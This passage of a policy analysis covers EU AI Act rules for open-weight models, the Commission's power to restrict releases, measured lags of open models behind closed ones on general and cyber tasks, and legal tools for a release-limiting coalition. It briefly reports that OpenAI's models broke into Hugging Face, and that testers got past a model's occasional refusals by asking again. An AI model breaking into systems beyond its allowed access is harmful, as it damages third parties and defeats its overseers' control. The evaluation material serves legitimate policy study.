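| When a developer must notify the Commission | Within two weeks of meeting the criteria | Within two weeks of meeting them or learning that the model will meet them |
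| Exemption for open-source models | A question to governments | Included, but not for models with systemic risk |
| How the Commission updates the threshold | By implementing act, on which a committee of member states votes | By delegated act, which gives governments less say |

The revisions eased the rules for small developers and tightened them for large ones. Mistral's first model, with about 7 billion parameters, was far too small to come near either threshold, so a company like Mistral no longer had to do the testing. The lower threshold affects strong open models such as the largest Llama 3.1 model, which, at about $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ operations, is well above the December threshold but would have fallen below the November one.

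The December draft deals with open release more directly in its list of factors that influence systemic risk, which includes "release and distribution strategies" and "the potential to remove guardrails". The draft thus treats publishing a model's weights as something that can make it more dangerous, but sets no special limit on doing so.

### Which clauses did the three governments weaken?

The four-part test for blocking gives different answers for different clauses:

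| Clause | Proposal | Objection by the three governments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full duties for every foundation model | Parliament, June 2023 | Yes, in writing | Weakened |
| Extra duties for the most powerful models | Spanish presidency, autumn 2023 | Yes, in writing | Adopted, with a lower threshold |
| Documentation duties for open models | Parliament, June 2023 | None on record specific to open models | Dropped, except for models with systemic risk |
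| Power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | In the draft of 28 November | None on record | Adopted |

The duties on every foundation model are the clearest case of dilution in the history of these international rules. The Parliament proposed them, the three governments opposed them in writing, and the final law was weaker. It is less certain how much that opposition changed the outcome. Spain was already offering tiered duties before the governments' paper appeared, so the Parliament would probably have had to give up part of Article 28b anyway. The testing duty still applied to every model ten days after the paper but had narrowed by 6 December, and the three governments probably contributed to that change. The delegations' comments from the eight days in between are not public, so this inference rests on timing and motive.

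This dilution also loosened the conditions on open release, because Article 28b applied before a developer published weights. It is therefore fair to say that the three governments helped weaken a release provision. But they objected to it because it imposed a duty on models in general, and there is no sign that they would have opposed a narrow rule against publishing dangerous weights.

The documents suggest that the request to exempt open-source models came from the Parliament rather than from national governments. The Parliament had already voted to exempt other open-source components, and in the November note the presidency asked governments whether they "could accept" the exemption, which would be an odd way to describe their own demand. Campaigners such as the Mozilla Foundation had also urged negotiators to consider "the special nature of open source". France would probably have wanted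 the exemption for Mistral, and may have asked for it privately.

The three governments opposed a second tier of extra duties for powerful models, and they lost. The final law includes one, with a computing threshold a tenth of that in the presidency's November draft.

### How the final rules treat an open model

Open models below the level of systemic risk get a partial exemption. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and share the model. A licence that excludes some users or uses, like Llama's, probably doesn't qualify. A developer that qualifies doesn't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or information for companies that build on the model. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي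 يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains.

A model with systemic risk loses the exemption, so even if its weights are public, its developer must test it (including by simulated attack), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. When the provisional deal leaked, Open Future wrote in *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) that the deal "largely excludes" open-source models from the obligations. That was fair for most open models of the time, but not for the models a release limit would target.

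The law presumes that a model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations belongs in this category. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold on the basis of its abilities, number of users or other criteria, so it can still include a dangerous model that needed less computation because of better training methods.

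The AI Act's duty to reduce systemic risks could by itself prevent a developer from publishing a model's weights, because some models are safe enough only behind a filter on the developer's servers. Paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments could prevent publication for the same reason, but those commitments let the company judge its own safeguards, whereas under the Act the Commission can disagree with the company's judgment.

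The European Commission's strongest power is in *Article 93*, which lets it request that developers "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". The Commission can fine a developer that ignores such a request. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

The Act also settles a question that the Seoul signatories left open. A developer that supplies a model free still makes it available on the market if it does so as part of a commercial activity, according to Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*. A company that posts weights for free download as part of its business is therefore covered. A university that publishes a model with no commercial purpose may not be, which could become a significant gap if public institutes ever train frontier models.

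This power became slightly broader during drafting. The presidency's November draft listed restriction, withdrawal and recall as examples of measures the Commission could demand after an evaluation had raised "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. The final article lists them as a separate item, without that condition. Read literally, the article lets the Commission restrict a release whenever this is "necessary and appropriate", though a court might read it more narrowly.

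Article 93 gives the Commission the legal power to stop a developer from publishing a model's weights, although it doesn't mention weights and forbids nothing until the Commission uses it. None of the G7, Seoul or summit texts gives a public authority that power.

### Before and after the weights are public

The power is most useful before the weights are published. A French company planning a training run of $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations, for example, would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross the threshold, possibly months before the model is finished. The Commission can request documents under Article 91 and test the model under Article 92. If its evaluators find that a little fine-tuning makes the model useful to bioterrorists, the Commission could ask the company to keep the weights private while still selling access through its servers.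 Before a formal request, the two sides can hold a "structured dialogue", in which the company offers commitments that the Commission then makes binding.

However, the company doesn't need the Commission's approval to publish. If it posts the weights while officials are still reading its documents, it risks a fine, but the model will already be public.

A recall would then achieve much less. The Act defines recall for AI systems as getting them returned, taken out of service or disabled, and none of these works well for a file that someone has already downloaded. The company could delete its official page, ask hosting sites to remove copies, stop supplying updates and tell business customers to stop using the model. That would deter casual users and many European companies, which worry about their reputation and legal risk. But Article 93 applies to developers, so it gives the Commission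 no power over private users who already have a copy.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. These include the largest Llama 3.1 model, so it is unlikely to be an early target for enforcement, even though it is above the threshold.

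The Commission first used its new powers on 29 August, when its AI Office sent two sets of formal information requests. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one set concerned safety and security, including independent evaluations and how developers monitor models already on the market. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks. Arab48 instead connects the figure of 30 with safety and security, and says the recipients included Chinese companies. Mondaq's account is more detailed and probably more reliable on this point.

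The Commission has not named the recipients, and a request does not mean that it has found a violation. Open-weight developers could well be among them, since the duty to summarise training data applies to open models too. These developers would find the questions about monitoring especially hard to answer, because they cannot see what people do with downloaded weights. There is no public sign that the Commission has restricted, withdrawn or recalled any model, open or closed. Nobody knows yet how it would treat a strong open-weight model that failed a safety test.

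The Commission may also lack the staff to act quickly. Its evaluation unit had 36 people shortly before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's work on the Act, urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively and complained that the EU had learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face in July. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, answered such doubts by arguing that the EU has enough tools and can draw on a panel of 60 scientific experts.

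### Governments that won concessions and lost control

France, Germany and Italy got lighter duties for smaller models and versions of two other things they had wanted. The three governments had proposed that codes of practice replace the legal duties; instead, developers can use the codes to show that they comply with those duties. Developers also had a year without fines after the duties began, much like the observation period in the joint paper. The voluntary texts do not show any middle power winning such specific concessions.

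Yet the French government can no longer decide alone whether Mistral may publish a powerful model. The Commission has exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, so if it asked Mistral to withhold weights, Mistral could go to the EU's courts but not to a sympathetic French regulator. Mistral never published the safety framework it had promised at Seoul, but it has signed the code of practice for general-purpose models. The threat of fines seems a likely reason for the difference, though signing the code is easier than following it.

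India, Japan, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates had no vote on the Act, but their developers have to follow it if they offer models on the EU market. The Emirates' Falcon models could therefore in principle face the same restrictions as Mistral's.

When EU governments and the Parliament amended the Act in 2026, the governments had a chance to take back some of the Commission's power to restrict and recall models. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the amendments postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 or later. But Article 93, which gives the Commission this power, appears unchanged, since it has no amendment mark in the Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026. The governments may have been content with the power, or they may have doubted that the Commission would use it.

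## Which countries can release dangerous weights

A release limit won't keep dangerous weights off the internet if it leaves out a country whose developers can publish what others withhold, so such a country matters even if its government takes no part in negotiations. If a country's developers can't publish such weights, its refusal to sign does little harm for now. How much a country matters in this sense depends on its lag, which is how many months or years its best releasable model is behind the best model in the world.

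The United States has a lag of zero, because American companies have the best models and could release the weights at any time, but they choose to keep them private. Dangerous capabilities therefore become public when another developer catches up and releases its weights. So far, that developer has usually been a Chinese company.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months between January and late May 2026, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch compared models using an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the world's leading model was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated the index many times from resampled results and treated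 an open model as having caught up with a leading model if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations.

That is a generous test. When Epoch required the open model's best estimate to be strictly higher, the average lag grew to six months. For example, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot published in April 2026, scored 151.6, ahead of GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) but behind Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025).

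Epoch gives two reasons why even six months may be too short. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. Developers of closed models also don't always release their best ones, and Epoch can only score models with enough public results.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models, rebuilt its Intelligence Index so that 60% of the score depends on private test sets or hidden answers. The rebuild widened the gap between the best closed model and the best open one from 3 points to 12. The new version also gives more weight to long practical tasks, so the hidden material may not explain the whole increase.

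The 12-point gap between Claude Opus 5.5 (58) and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro (46) understated how far open models trailed at the time, because Moonshot had not yet published the weights of K3.1 Pro. 杨 (2026) reports in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* that the best models anyone could download, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, scored 32, which put them 26 points behind Claude Opus 5.5. Moonshot had promised the K3.1 Pro weights by 4 November, and in the same month Anthropic raised the top score to 65 with Claude Fable 5.2, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

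Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who researches language models, instead measures how far behind each open model was on the day its weights came out. He uses a related index that Artificial Analysis keeps fixed so that models from different years can be compared. According to a Japanese summary of his results, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at release, Kimi K3 was 95, DeepSeek's R1 was 130, and most others were between two and six months behind.

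A model's lag is smallest when it is released. By 3 December, no stronger open model had been published, and K3.1 Pro's lag had grown by a day each day since its release, to 93 days. Epoch's average includes these periods of waiting for a stronger open model, which is one reason it is longer than the lags in Raschka's best cases.

### The lag on cyber tasks

A release limit would concern particular dangers, which an average over many benchmarks may measure poorly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier on cyberattacks alone. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two Chinese models and two kinds of test.

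The first test has 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher, and models get five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it.

The other is a set of simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish without help. One has about 20 machines and 32 steps, and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier, while DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far as a weaker closed model that was seven months older. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence because it has few such networks, and because a model may stall when it can't break into the next machine or when it loses track of a long plan. The networks also have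 no active defenders.

AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for models published between January and September 2025. It made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, which may have made them look slightly weaker than they are. But the result doesn't show that open models will soon match the unusually large jumps in cyber ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. AISI also warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities, so a limit aimed at biological weapons would need a separate measurement of the lag in biology.

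Later results suggest that the gap has stopped closing, or at least that it depends on the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on cyber in October 2026. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model on cyber when it was released, but was significantly weaker than the best closed American models. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 in a joint test by CAISI and AISI but still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin.

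| Measurement | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch, general ability, January to May 2026 | The best available each day | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Raschka, general ability on the day of release | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 and 5 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch, cyber ability, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

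A model several months behind can still do harm. Software makers often publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update, which gives attackers time to work out the flaw. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working attacks for six releases of the Firefox browser, at roughly $1,000 each. Refusals did little to hinder the other tests. Kimi K3 helped develop attacks without refusing, and when DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's tasks, the testers asked again.

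Running these models is cheap too. A long attempt on AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

### France after Mistral Large 4

All of the open models in the table above are Chinese. France is the middle power closest to adding one. In early October 2026, the French company Mistral previewed Mistral Large 4, a trillion-parameter model, and trained it for three more weeks. It published the weights on 29 October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). The model was presented on Hugging Face the same day under its nickname, Le Chonk (merve, 2026, *Welcome Le Chonk*).

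Mistral calls it the best open-weight model for coding and published comparisons with its rivals. FrontierCode 2.0 tests whether the people who maintain a program would accept a model's changes to it, Terminal-Bench 4.0 tests work at a computer's command line, and the Cyber Index tests finding and repairing security flaws. The figures are percentages:

| Model | Country | FrontierCode 2.0 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Cyber Index |
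|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | France | 19.7 | 41 | 51 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | China | 19.3 | 31 | 57 |
| GLM-5.3 | China | 17.8 | 40 | 36 |
| Kimi K3 | China | 17.3 | 21 | 41 |
| Muse Spark Open (Meta) | United States | – | 6 | – |

Mistral leads only narrowly in coding. It is one point ahead of GLM-5.3 on Terminal-Bench, and its lead on FrontierCode may depend on which version of DeepSeek's model it is compared with. 杨 reports that Artificial Analysis gave the 17 October version 28% on FrontierCode, the highest score at the time for any model with published weights. Artificial Analysis runs the test in its own way, so its figure isn't strictly comparable with Mistral's. DeepSeek and another Chinese model, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, are clearly ahead of Mistral on the Cyber Index. The comparison doesn't include Kimi K3.1 Pro.

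Even so, Mistral Large 4 is comparable to the Chinese models on these tests, which is a large change. In April 2024 Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B scored 121.2 on Epoch AI's index, a little below the 126.0 that the original GPT-4 had scored 13 months earlier. Three tests of coding and cyber skills can't establish how far a model lags in general ability, and a company chooses which tests to advertise. But anyone who still assumes that France is a year behind China should have good evidence for it.

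Mistral also reports that the new model refuses 96.6% of malicious cyber requests, more than any other open model it measured. Users can remove those refusals, so a limit on releases would depend more on the European Commission's power to ask Mistral to withhold a model that poses a systemic risk. The Commission has the same power over Moonshot and DeepSeek if they offer such models on the EU market, but its requests would probably be much harder to enforce against companies based in China.

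### The other middle powers

A conference talk summarised in Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape* names France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates as the notable contributors after the dominant United States and China. Japan, India, Canada and Switzerland also have open models. The table gives a prominent example from each country other than France, though developers often replace these models.

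| Country | Model | Parameters | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | SK Telecom's A.X K1 | 519 billion | Trained from scratch |
| United Arab Emirates | K2 Think V2, from the Institute of Foundation Models | 70 billion | The institute's own base model |
| Japan | Rakuten AI 3.0 | About 700 billion | DeepSeek V3 |
| India | Sarvam 105B | 105 billion | Trained from scratch |
| Canada | Cohere's Command A | 111 billion | Trained from scratch; non-commercial licence |
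| Switzerland | Apertus 70B | 70 billion | Trained from scratch |

No one regularly measures these countries' lag, because Epoch and AISI track the best open models regardless of country. The Swiss and Emirati models share the top score, 89 out of 100, on Artificial Analysis's Openness Index, which measures whether developers publish data and methods as well as weights. Artificial Analysis lists no current Intelligence Index score for either. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an American model that is almost as open, scores 14 on the Intelligence Index, compared with 32 for the two leading Chinese models in late October. A country's models can therefore be very open without being capable enough to raise biosecurity concerns.

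The Intelligence Index can underrate national models because Artificial Analysis builds it mainly from English text and scores other languages, including Japanese, Korean, Hindi and Arabic, separately. A model that serves Korean civil servants well may therefore score poorly. This hardly matters for a release limit, since an attacker will use whichever language works best.

American companies also publish weaker models than their Chinese rivals. Meta's Muse Spark Open did badly on Terminal-Bench, and Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind at release on Raschka's measure. This is at least partly a choice, because these companies or others in the United States keep much stronger models private. If the United States decided to compete with China in open weights, the public lag could disappear without any action by a middle power.

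Lack of computing power explains less of the middle powers' lag than one might expect. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ operations and DeepSeek trained V4-Pro with $9.7 \times 10^{24}$. Apertus has 70 billion parameters and learned from about 15 trillion tokens, so by the usual formula

$$C \approx 6 \times (7 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) \approx 6.3 \times 10^{24}.$$

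Switzerland used about as much computing as Moonshot and got a far weaker model. Some of the difference comes from design, since Kimi K2.5 gets more from the same computing by using only a small part of its parameters for each token. Data, later training on practical tasks and experienced staff probably account for much of the rest. A middle power could acquire these fairly quickly, as Mistral seems to have done, so its lag is less likely to last than one caused by a shortage of data centres.

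Epoch's estimates also suggest that limits based on training compute can miss capable models. Both Chinese models fall below $10^{25}$ operations, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk and CFG wanted to ban open release. A coalition that adopted CFG's limit would therefore have allowed the release of both. DeepSeek V4-Pro is 3% below the threshold, yet on AISI's short cyber tasks it matched a closed model that had led the field five months earlier.

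### National models built on Chinese ones

Some middle powers are much further behind than their published models suggest, because those models are built on foreign ones. In March 2026 the Japanese internet company Rakuten released Rakuten AI 3.0, a large model for Japanese. Users found from its configuration file that it builds on DeepSeek V3. SEA-LION, Singapore's national programme for models in South-East Asian languages, based a recent version on Alibaba's Qwen. The Emirates' first K2 Think, released in 2025, was also a version of Qwen, though its developer later trained its own base model.

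Adapting a base model is legitimate if the developer follows the licence. The adapted model inherits nearly all of its general ability from the base, including abilities the developer never tested for.

An adapted model also inherits its base model's lag behind the frontier. Suppose Rakuten takes three months to adapt a Chinese model that is four months behind at release. The Japanese version then comes out seven months behind. If Chinese companies stopped publishing models, Rakuten could keep using the last one it had downloaded, but that model would fall another month behind every month. A year after the halt, it would be 16 months behind before Rakuten began adapting it.

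Rakuten could switch to another base model, such as Mistral Large 4, and American companies might offer stronger open models if their Chinese rivals withdrew. A halt to Chinese releases would therefore increase Japan's and Singapore's lags most if France and the United States also stopped releasing open models. South Korean and Indian developers who train from scratch would lose less, though they also learn from the methods and code that Chinese companies publish.

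The effect would be smaller if China withheld only models above a capability threshold. Rakuten could still adapt a model just below the dangerous level and try to raise its capabilities further, which is easier than building one from scratch.

China's own lag may similarly depend on others. The Decoder suggests that distillation, training a model on another model's answers, may help explain why Kimi K3 trails further on cyberattacks than on other tasks. If so, the four-month lag partly reflects how easily Chinese companies can query American models, and tighter access or export controls could lengthen it.

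### How much delay a coalition would gain

A simple calculation shows which states a coalition would need. Suppose a group of countries agrees that their developers will withhold weights above some level of danger. Let $L_j$ be the lag of country $j$ in months, and let $C$ be the set of members. When a closed American model first reaches the dangerous level, the public gets a model of that level after the shortest lag among the countries outside the coalition. Today the wait is four months, so the delay gained is

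$$D(C) = \min_{j \notin C} L_j - 4.$$

This example uses lags of 4 months for China, 10 for France and 14 for South Korea. Only China's lag was measured, and it is Epoch's average for general ability. The lags for France and South Korea are illustrative, and the example assumes that the remaining countries have longer lags than South Korea.

| Members | First to publish | Months after the closed model | Delay gained |
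|---|---|---|---|
| United States | China | 4 | 0 |
| United States and every middle power | China | 4 | 0 |
| United States and China | France | 10 | 6 |
| United States, China and France | South Korea | 14 | 10 |

On these numbers, a coalition without China gains no delay, however many middle powers join. With China, the delay is six months, and adding France raises it to ten. South Korea's membership lengthens the delay only if France is also a member.

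The calculation assumes that members keep their word, that nobody steals the weights, and that a country's general lag is also its lag in whatever makes the model dangerous. It also assumes, too pessimistically, that every country outside the coalition publishes as soon as it can. The United States has no lag, so this would mean that American companies would publish their best models at once if their government did not join, but they have mostly not done so. Mistral might also hold back a model it considered dangerous, whether or not France had joined. The table therefore gives the delay a coalition could count on, and the real delay might be longer.

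The assumption of fixed lags is more problematic, because China's membership changes what others can build. The next table varies the lags, again using illustrative values.

| Case | Gain with the United States and China | Gain when France joins them |
|---|---|---|
| Lags stay at 10 for France and 14 for South Korea | 6 | 10 |
| South Korea relied on Chinese models, and its lag grows to 20 | 6 | 16 |
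| France relied on them too, and its lag grows to 13 | 9 | 16 |
| France is only 5 months behind to begin with | 1 | 10 |

In the second case, South Korea's dependence does not help a coalition of the United States and China, because France still publishes first. It adds six months to the delay only if France joins the coalition. Dependence lengthens the delay when the next country able to publish is the dependent one. France's Mistral says it trained Large 4 from scratch on European machines, so the third case is less likely than the second, unless Mistral relies on Chinese research more than its statement suggests.

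The last case is the most worrying for anyone planning such a coalition. If Mistral Large 4 means that France is now five months behind the frontier rather than ten, American and Chinese restraint together would gain one month, and France's signature would add nine more. France would then be nearly as important as China, but only if China joins, because without China the gain is zero in every row.

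How much a six-month lag helps depends on what defenders do with it. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, when people with access to the best closed models can repair weaknesses before attackers have equally good tools. OpenAI has limited its GPT-6 Cyber model to approved security customers, and in testing the model found 81 previously unknown serious flaws in Firefox, according to PYMNTS. A software company can repair many such flaws in six months. Vaccines, air filters and stockpiles of protective equipment take longer, so the same lag would probably help less against a model that helps people make pathogens.

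### The theory of weakest links

Economists have studied problems of this shape for decades. In *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), the American economist Jack Hirshleifer imagined a low-lying island where each citizen builds a sea wall on their own stretch of coast. The sea comes in at the lowest point, so everyone's protection equals the height of the lowest wall:

$$X = \min(x_1, x_2, \ldots, x_n).$$

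The delay before dangerous weights become public is a "weakest-link" good, meaning that the smallest contribution determines what everyone gets. Contributions to ordinary public goods add up, while for "best-shot" goods, such as a scientific discovery, only the greatest effort counts. A country that withholds its weights contributes an unlimited delay, so the world's delay is the shortest lag behind the frontier among the countries that publish.

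Hirshleifer's result was fairly hopeful. People are tempted to let others provide an ordinary public good. On the island, though, a citizen who builds a low wall floods their own house along with everyone else's, so people who want protection have good reason to match their neighbours, and no reason to build higher than the lowest wall. The danger is that everyone expects someone else to build low, and so builds low too.

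Scott Barrett, an economist who studies treaties, applied the idea to the eradication of disease in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). As long as smallpox survived anywhere, travellers could carry it back into countries that had eliminated it. Britain and the United States stopped routine vaccination in the early 1970s, but the risk of imported cases remained until the last natural outbreak ended in Somalia in 1977. Each country that eliminated smallpox made elimination elsewhere more valuable, because no country could gain the full benefit until the last one was free of the disease. The countries where smallpox remained also wanted to be rid of it, though they often needed money and staff from abroad.

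Publishing weights differs from both examples in ways that make cooperation harder. A state that lets its developers publish a dangerous model bears only part of the harm, but gains cheaper AI for its own companies, independence from foreign suppliers, and prestige. Its incentive to publish may also grow as other states stop. While Chinese companies publish freely, Mistral has to compete with several equally good open models. If the Chinese companies stopped, Mistral would have the strongest open model, and many governments, including Japan's and Brazil's, would want to build on it.

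In Barrett's account, the last cases of smallpox were in poor countries with few doctors, and the remedy was to help them. For model weights, the weak point is the most capable country outside the coalition, because its releases would end the delay. A country without capable developers does no harm by staying out. A coalition can therefore leave out most of the world's governments at first, but not permanently, because a country two years behind would reach the same level two years later. By then, the members would need either its agreement or defences that don't depend on delay.

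## What law can do about published weights

A government that joins a coalition to withhold dangerous weights has to bind its own developers. Its legal tools work best before anyone has downloaded the weights, as do the European Commission's powers under the AI Act. The table covers each stage from the developer's servers to the model's users.

| Tool | Who must act | What a country outside the coalition could undo | Middle powers with a lever |
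|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory tests or a licence before publication | The developer's home government | Its own developers could publish an equally dangerous model | France (through the EU), South Korea, Canada, the Emirates |
| Export licence for the first publication | The developer's home government | It could welcome developers who move there to publish | The same states, and India and Japan |
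| Takedown duties on repositories | Countries where the repository has offices or many users | It could host another copy | EU members acting together, India |
| Customer checks by cloud companies | Every country with large data centres | It could rent computers to customers whom others refuse | Japan, India, France, the Emirates |
| Procurement ban | Each government, for its own offices | Nothing, since the ban covers only the buyer | Any government with a large budget |
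| Import restriction | The country where the users live | It could go on supplying everyone else | The EU, India, Japan, Brazil |

### Tests and licences before publication

A testing duty requires a developer to submit its model to examiners, but the developer can then publish it without permission, perhaps after fixing what they found. A licence requires the developer to wait for permission. Only a government with authority over the developer can impose either. The European Commission's powers over Mistral do not include approving releases in advance. The United Arab Emirates could act more simply, because the Abu Dhabi government runs the institute that publishes the Falcon models.

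The United States has started to review frontier models before release, but apparently not open-weight ones. Rogin and Frankel report in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI* that an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework of disclosure and security review. A White House official told them the framework was finished but gave no details. The claim that it excludes open-weight models rests on a single report, by Park (2026) for the trade site Forkast. If that report is right, the reviews cover models that a company can still withdraw after release, but not open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw.

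People who disagree about open weights have asked for tests that cover both open and closed models. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wants a federal agency to test every model and thinks a ban would be wrong. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* also rejects bans, but argues that developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level whether or not they publish their weights. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, supports compulsory tests for sufficiently capable models, open or closed, according to dri.es' *Responsibility follows control*.

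Any such test needs a pass mark. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) compares the EU, the United States, China, Britain and international forums, and finds no common standard for when a developer should release an advanced model openly. It proposes tiers of openness based on a risk assessment. Without an agreed standard, a French examiner could pass a model that a Korean examiner would fail, and the published weights would then be available in both countries.

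An American licence would also face a constitutional problem. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but wants any licensing system to include free-speech protections. The nearest precedent is encryption. In the early 1990s the US government treated strong encryption software as a munition. After Phil Zimmermann's program PGP spread over the internet in 1991, prosecutors investigated him for about three years, then dropped the case. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that the government could not require a licence to publish encryption source code, though it later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. A court might well treat weights differently, because programmers read source code but nobody reads billions of weights. A licence would probably survive more easily in Canada and Europe, where courts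 usually weigh free expression against public safety.

### Why export control fits badly

Export control seems the natural tool because it already covers software and technical knowledge. A government keeps a list of dual-use items, and a company needs a licence to send a listed item abroad. Much of that list comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 states coordinate controls on arms and dual-use goods. France, India, Japan and South Korea take part, but China and the United Arab Emirates don't. Each participant writes the agreed items into its own law, as the EU does in the European Commission's *List of dual-use items referred to in Article 3 of this Regulation* (2025).

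The Wassenaar controls exempt technology and software in the public domain, meaning anything that people may pass on without restriction apart from copyright. Weights under a permissive licence therefore seem to qualify once they are online. The Canadian version, from Global Affairs Canada, does not apply to technology "in the public domain" or to basic scientific research, and an older EU list reproduced by EU Monitor exempts public-domain software. The UAE Cabinet's *Schedule of Goods Subject to Control and Non-Proliferation* (2025) copies the exemption for technology, although the Emirates do not belong to the arrangement. The exemption is much older than the dispute over open weights and mainly protects scientists and publishers, so it isn't evidence that a middle power wanted to shield its AI developers.

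The exemption doesn't cover weights that a company is about to post, because they are not yet public, so a government could demand a licence for the first upload. The Dutch government did this with a scientific paper in 2012, when it told the virologist Ron Fouchier that he needed an export licence to publish his experiments on making bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. Fouchier applied under protest and got the licence. A court backed the government in 2013, but an appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 without deciding whether publication required a licence.

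The flu virus was already on a control list, but Wassenaar has no comparable entry for model weights, and adding one takes consensus. Russia, a member, has vetoed updates to the list since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*. South Korea became chair of the plenary in January 2026, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement, so a government sympathetic to open weights now helps to run the meetings. But while Russia blocks updates, South Korea can't get an entry for weights added and doesn't need to oppose one.

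France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Finland and Sweden have got around the veto by adopting national control lists for some emerging technologies. According to Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026), any other EU member may then require licences for the items on such a list. France could therefore list the weights of models above a capability threshold, and Germany could apply the French entry to German exporters, without Russian consent. Under EU law, making software available online to people outside the EU already counts as an export. The EU list's general notes, including the public-domain exemption, also apply to national lists unless the national entry provides otherwise, so the French entry would need to specify that first publication requires a licence.

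Even a well-drafted entry would fit awkwardly, because a licensing officer normally asks who will receive the item and what they will do with it, and a public upload has no particular recipient. Just Security points out that controls on open models would end open access by forcing developers to check their customers' identities, and would do little about misuse at home. Licensing publication therefore amounts to deciding whether to allow it at all. That is a drawback for a government that wants to supervise ordinary trade, but it may be acceptable for a few models so dangerous that nobody should publish them.

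### The American weights rule and the June 2026 order

The Biden administration put model weights on the US control list in January 2025, in its last week in office. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* describes a new control on the weights of "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". The threshold was $10^{26}$ training operations. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) said the rule did not "in any way inhibit the publication of model weights for open-weight models".

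Oddly, the exemption meant that a company would have needed a licence to sell a copy of its model to one buyer in a country of concern, but not to give an equally capable model to the whole world. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* attributes the exemption to the fact that weights cannot be contained once published. That is a good reason not to police later copying, but it does little to justify exempting the first upload. The administration may have seen no urgent need to regulate it, since its study six months earlier had advised against restrictions and the largest Llama 3.1 model was well below the threshold.

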